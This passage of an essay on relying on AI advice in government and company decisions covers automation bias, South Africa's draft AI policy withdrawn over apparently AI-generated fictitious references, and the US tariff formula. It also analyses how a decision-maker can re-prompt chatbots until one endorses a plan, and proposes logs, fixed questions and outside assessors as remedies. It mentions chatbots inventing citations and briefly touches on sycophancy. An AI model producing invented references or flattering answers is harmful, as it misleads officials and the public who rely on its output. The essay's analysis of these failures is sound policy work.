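Time and expertise do not remove the problem entirely. Automation bias can lead otherwise knowledgeable users to make obvious errors, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024). The paper examines accidents involving Tesla's driver-assistance system, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and US Army and Navy air defences, and recommends changes to training, design and procedures. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification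 failed and three people died. An established practice of defaulting to the automated settings contributed to the accidents. A ministry could create a similar default by making a chatbot's summary the first page of every briefing.

Incentives may matter more than knowledge of how AI advice fails. Horowitz (2026) expects growing experience with AI to reduce automation bias, but argues that whether AI makes nuclear conflict more likely will depend fundamentally on whether states trust their ability to retaliate after an attack. States that doubt this ability are more likely to adopt AI in ways that dangerously speed up escalation. By analogy, an AI company that fears losing to a rival might rely on quick AI advice even if its staff know its flaws.

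### South Africa's invented references

South Africa's draft National AI Policy accidentally provided the nearest thing to a direct test in AI governance. The draft proposed several watchdogs and an insurance fund for people harmed by AI, according to Semafor's *South Africa withdraws AI policy over AI-generated sources* (2026). The Cabinet approved it on 25 March 2026, and the government published it on 10 April for two months of public comment, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026).

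Moonstone's *Draft AI policy scrapped after fake citation findings* reports that on 24 April an organisation called Article One wrote to the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, about problems with the draft. The next day the news outlet News24 reported that at least six of its 67 references were fictitious. Some named real journals, including *AI & Society*, whose editors confirmed that they had never published the articles. Malatsi withdrew the policy on 26 April.

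According to Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026), the minister said "the most plausible explanation" was AI-generated citations that nobody had properly verified, and that "this should not have happened". *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* (Whitehead, 2026) takes its headline from his later, plainer account.

The department, the minister and the Cabinet all had the document before the public did, and none of them stopped it. If the six references known to be invented were the only ones, a reviewer who looked up 10 references at random would have had a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one of them, and looking up 20 would have raised that to 89 per cent. This was a failure to check references, and a few hours' work would probably have prevented it. An AI tool connected to a library catalogue could have done the same work, so the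 case is not only evidence against AI assistance.

The invented references also do not show that a chatbot proposed the watchdogs or the insurance fund, or that these were bad ideas. The drafters may have settled on their proposals and then asked a chatbot for sources to support them. That would be a misuse of AI, but AI advice would not have changed the policy.

Six bad references still helped delay South Africa's AI policy by most of a year. BusinessTech's *Officials suspended over fake AI sources in government policy* (2026) reports four suspensions across two departments, two of them in Malatsi's. By late May, his department had announced an outside expert panel and new internal controls on AI, according to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*. Whitehead (2026) reports in *South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027,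 Official Says* that the public will not see a new draft before that month.

South Africa's case is not the only one. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five cases in which AI errors entered official or quasi-official documents. The list cannot show how common the problem is, because it leaves out documents that staff checked successfully and errors that nobody has found. It probably also over-represents invented references, which are easier to expose than slanted summaries of real ones.

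### The tariff formula

The American tariffs of April 2025 are a weaker case, because nobody has shown that officials used a chatbot. The published formula contained several Greek letters, but two of them had the values 0.25 and 4, which multiply to one and so change nothing, as Roberts (2025), in *Trump’s tariff formula has fancy Greek symbols. No one is sure why*, explains. What remained was simple:

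tariff rate = (US trade deficit with a country ÷ US imports from it) ÷ 2

If the United States bought $100 billion of goods from a country and sold it $60 billion, the deficit would be $40 billion and the tariff 20 per cent. A White House spokesman insisted that officials had "literally calculated tariff and non tariff barriers". But Axios' *How to read the White House's tariff formula* (2025) points out that nothing in the formula represents a barrier to American exports.

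*Trump Tariffs Show Signs of Being Written by AI* (Tangermann) describes the best-known test. After the tariff announcement, a cryptocurrency trader asked ChatGPT for "an easy way" to calculate tariffs that would put the US on an even footing on trade deficits, with a 10 per cent minimum. ChatGPT suggested dividing the deficit by imports, but warned that this ignored retaliation, supply chains and how buyers respond to prices. Grok gave a similar answer and warned of higher costs for American consumers, and Claude added comparable caveats.

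The trader already knew what the tariffs looked like, and he hinted at the answer by mentioning the deficit and asking for something easy. The test shows that a chatbot could have produced the formula, but an aide could also have produced it with a calculator.

The tariff formula could also plausibly have come from a person, Trump's trade adviser Peter Navarro. Newsquawk's *US President Trump reportedly personally selected the formula for determining country-specific tariffs* relays a *Washington Post* reporter's account that the president chose the formula from a menu of options, and that it resembled methods Navarro had backed before. When the London Freelance Branch of Britain's journalists' union asked chatbots for a reference, Claude named a book by Navarro. The branch suggests that the chatbots may have learned the idea from him. If so, the White House and the chatbots could have produced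 the same formula because both got it from Navarro.

Officials gave conflicting accounts of who produced the tariff formula. According to *Trump's tariff formula is still wrong*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, the White House first credited the Council of Economic Advisers. The council's chairman then attributed the formula to someone else in the administration, and another adviser pointed to the US Trade Representative.

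If the *Post*'s account is right, the case is discouraging for optimists about AI advisors, whether or not anyone used a chatbot. Aides in several agencies had spent weeks on more sophisticated methods, so the president had better advice available and chose something else. He could have ignored a chatbot's warning too.

### Choosing the answer first

Herald Business' *New York Times White House reporters publish 'Regime Change'* summarises a book in which Maggie Haberman and Jonathan Swan report that Trump distrusted the official trade data and told aides to search Google for numbers he liked better. When the tariffs drew criticism, he blamed Navarro. A chatbot would make it easier to replace official data, since it can supply an argument as well as a number, and easier to shift blame, since it cannot dispute it.

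This is motivated use, in which someone consults an advisor to support a decision they have already made. It differs from sycophancy because the user creates the slant. Even a model that never flattered anyone could be used this way if its answers varied.

A decision-maker can choose which AI model to ask. The nine models in Kohli's study disagreed on 681 of 1,000 questions, and on any of those, a person who disliked one model's verdict could have found another model that gave a different one. The decision-maker can also word the question to hint at the answer they want, as Marsh's two emails did, or keep asking if neither approach works.

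Suppose that half of all plans are good, and that each time someone asks, a chatbot has an 80 per cent chance of endorsing a good plan and a 20 per cent chance of endorsing a bad one. An executive asks about a plan up to a set number of times, stops if the chatbot endorses it, and shows the board only the endorsement.

| Most attempts the executive will make | Chance of an endorsement for a bad plan | How confident the board should be that the plan is good |
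|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 3 | 49% | 67% |
| 5 | 67% | 60% |
| 10 | 89% | 53% |

A board that thinks it is seeing the first answer will be 80 per cent confident in every row. With ten attempts permitted, the endorsement provides almost no evidence. The calculation treats the attempts as independent. This exaggerates the effect of repeating an identical prompt, but rewording the question or changing chatbots would restore much of the variation.

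People can do this with human advisors too, even unintentionally, as when Anthropic followed up on only the worrying answers in its staff survey. But staff notice when a manager asks the same thing four times and may talk about it, while a person can repeat a chatbot conversation privately in minutes.

Shulman wants a trusted AI to give brave politicians political cover. Politicians who picked only the advice that suited them could also use that cover, unless the public could see the other answers.

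### Logs, fixed questions and outside assessors

A complete log would show whether someone had asked repeatedly. If the board in the example saw four refusals followed by an endorsement, it should be less than 2 per cent confident that the plan was good, compared with 80 per cent if it saw only the endorsement. A log would also help settle disputes like the one over the tariffs. As the London Freelance Branch points out, Peter Kyle's published ChatGPT history shows what he asked, whereas the tariff case rests on a resemblance.

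The evidence on whether logs change behaviour is indirect. In the medical trials that Kwan and colleagues combined, prompts worked better when doctors had to record a reason for declining the advice. But those doctors had no obvious wish for a particular answer, and the comparison was between different systems, so something else may have caused the difference. Logs also don't cover private accounts, and governments have resisted releasing official logs. A minister who expects publication might ask awkward questions on a personal phone instead, and the official log would still look complete without them.

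Fixing the questions in advance would prevent decision-makers from rewording them until the AI gave the answer they wanted. Scientists do something similar when they preregister a study, as Horowitz and Kahn did, by stating their hypotheses and methods before they see the results. A company could choose the model, the exact prompt and the number of runs before its safety tests begin, then report every answer. Staff could still ask follow-up questions if they labelled them as such.

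But a fixed question can still be a bad one, as it was in Anthropic's staff survey, so someone without a stake in the result should write or review the prompt. The prompt should ask about both approving and delaying the release, since models may lean towards "no" or towards the default.

There is better evidence that outside assessors find errors. METR identified the flaws in the survey, and journalists found the invented references within about two weeks of publication. In both cases the outsiders worked from a document the organisation had shown them. News24 could check the references because they were public, but nobody outside an AI company can check a test result that the company has withheld. An assessor who sees only the final memo also cannot tell whether the chatbot gave other answers first.

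An assessor's independence matters as much as its access. A company that picks its own assessor and can veto what the assessor publishes can select favourable advice, just as it can with chatbots. Combining the remedies would address more of these problems. The assessor could approve the questions in advance and later compare the log with the memo. No study has tested that arrangement on real AI governance decisions. A company could begin with a small trial, randomly assigning some internal reviews to the arrangement and counting how often reviewers changed their recommendation. It would still need another way to find out whether the changes were improvements.
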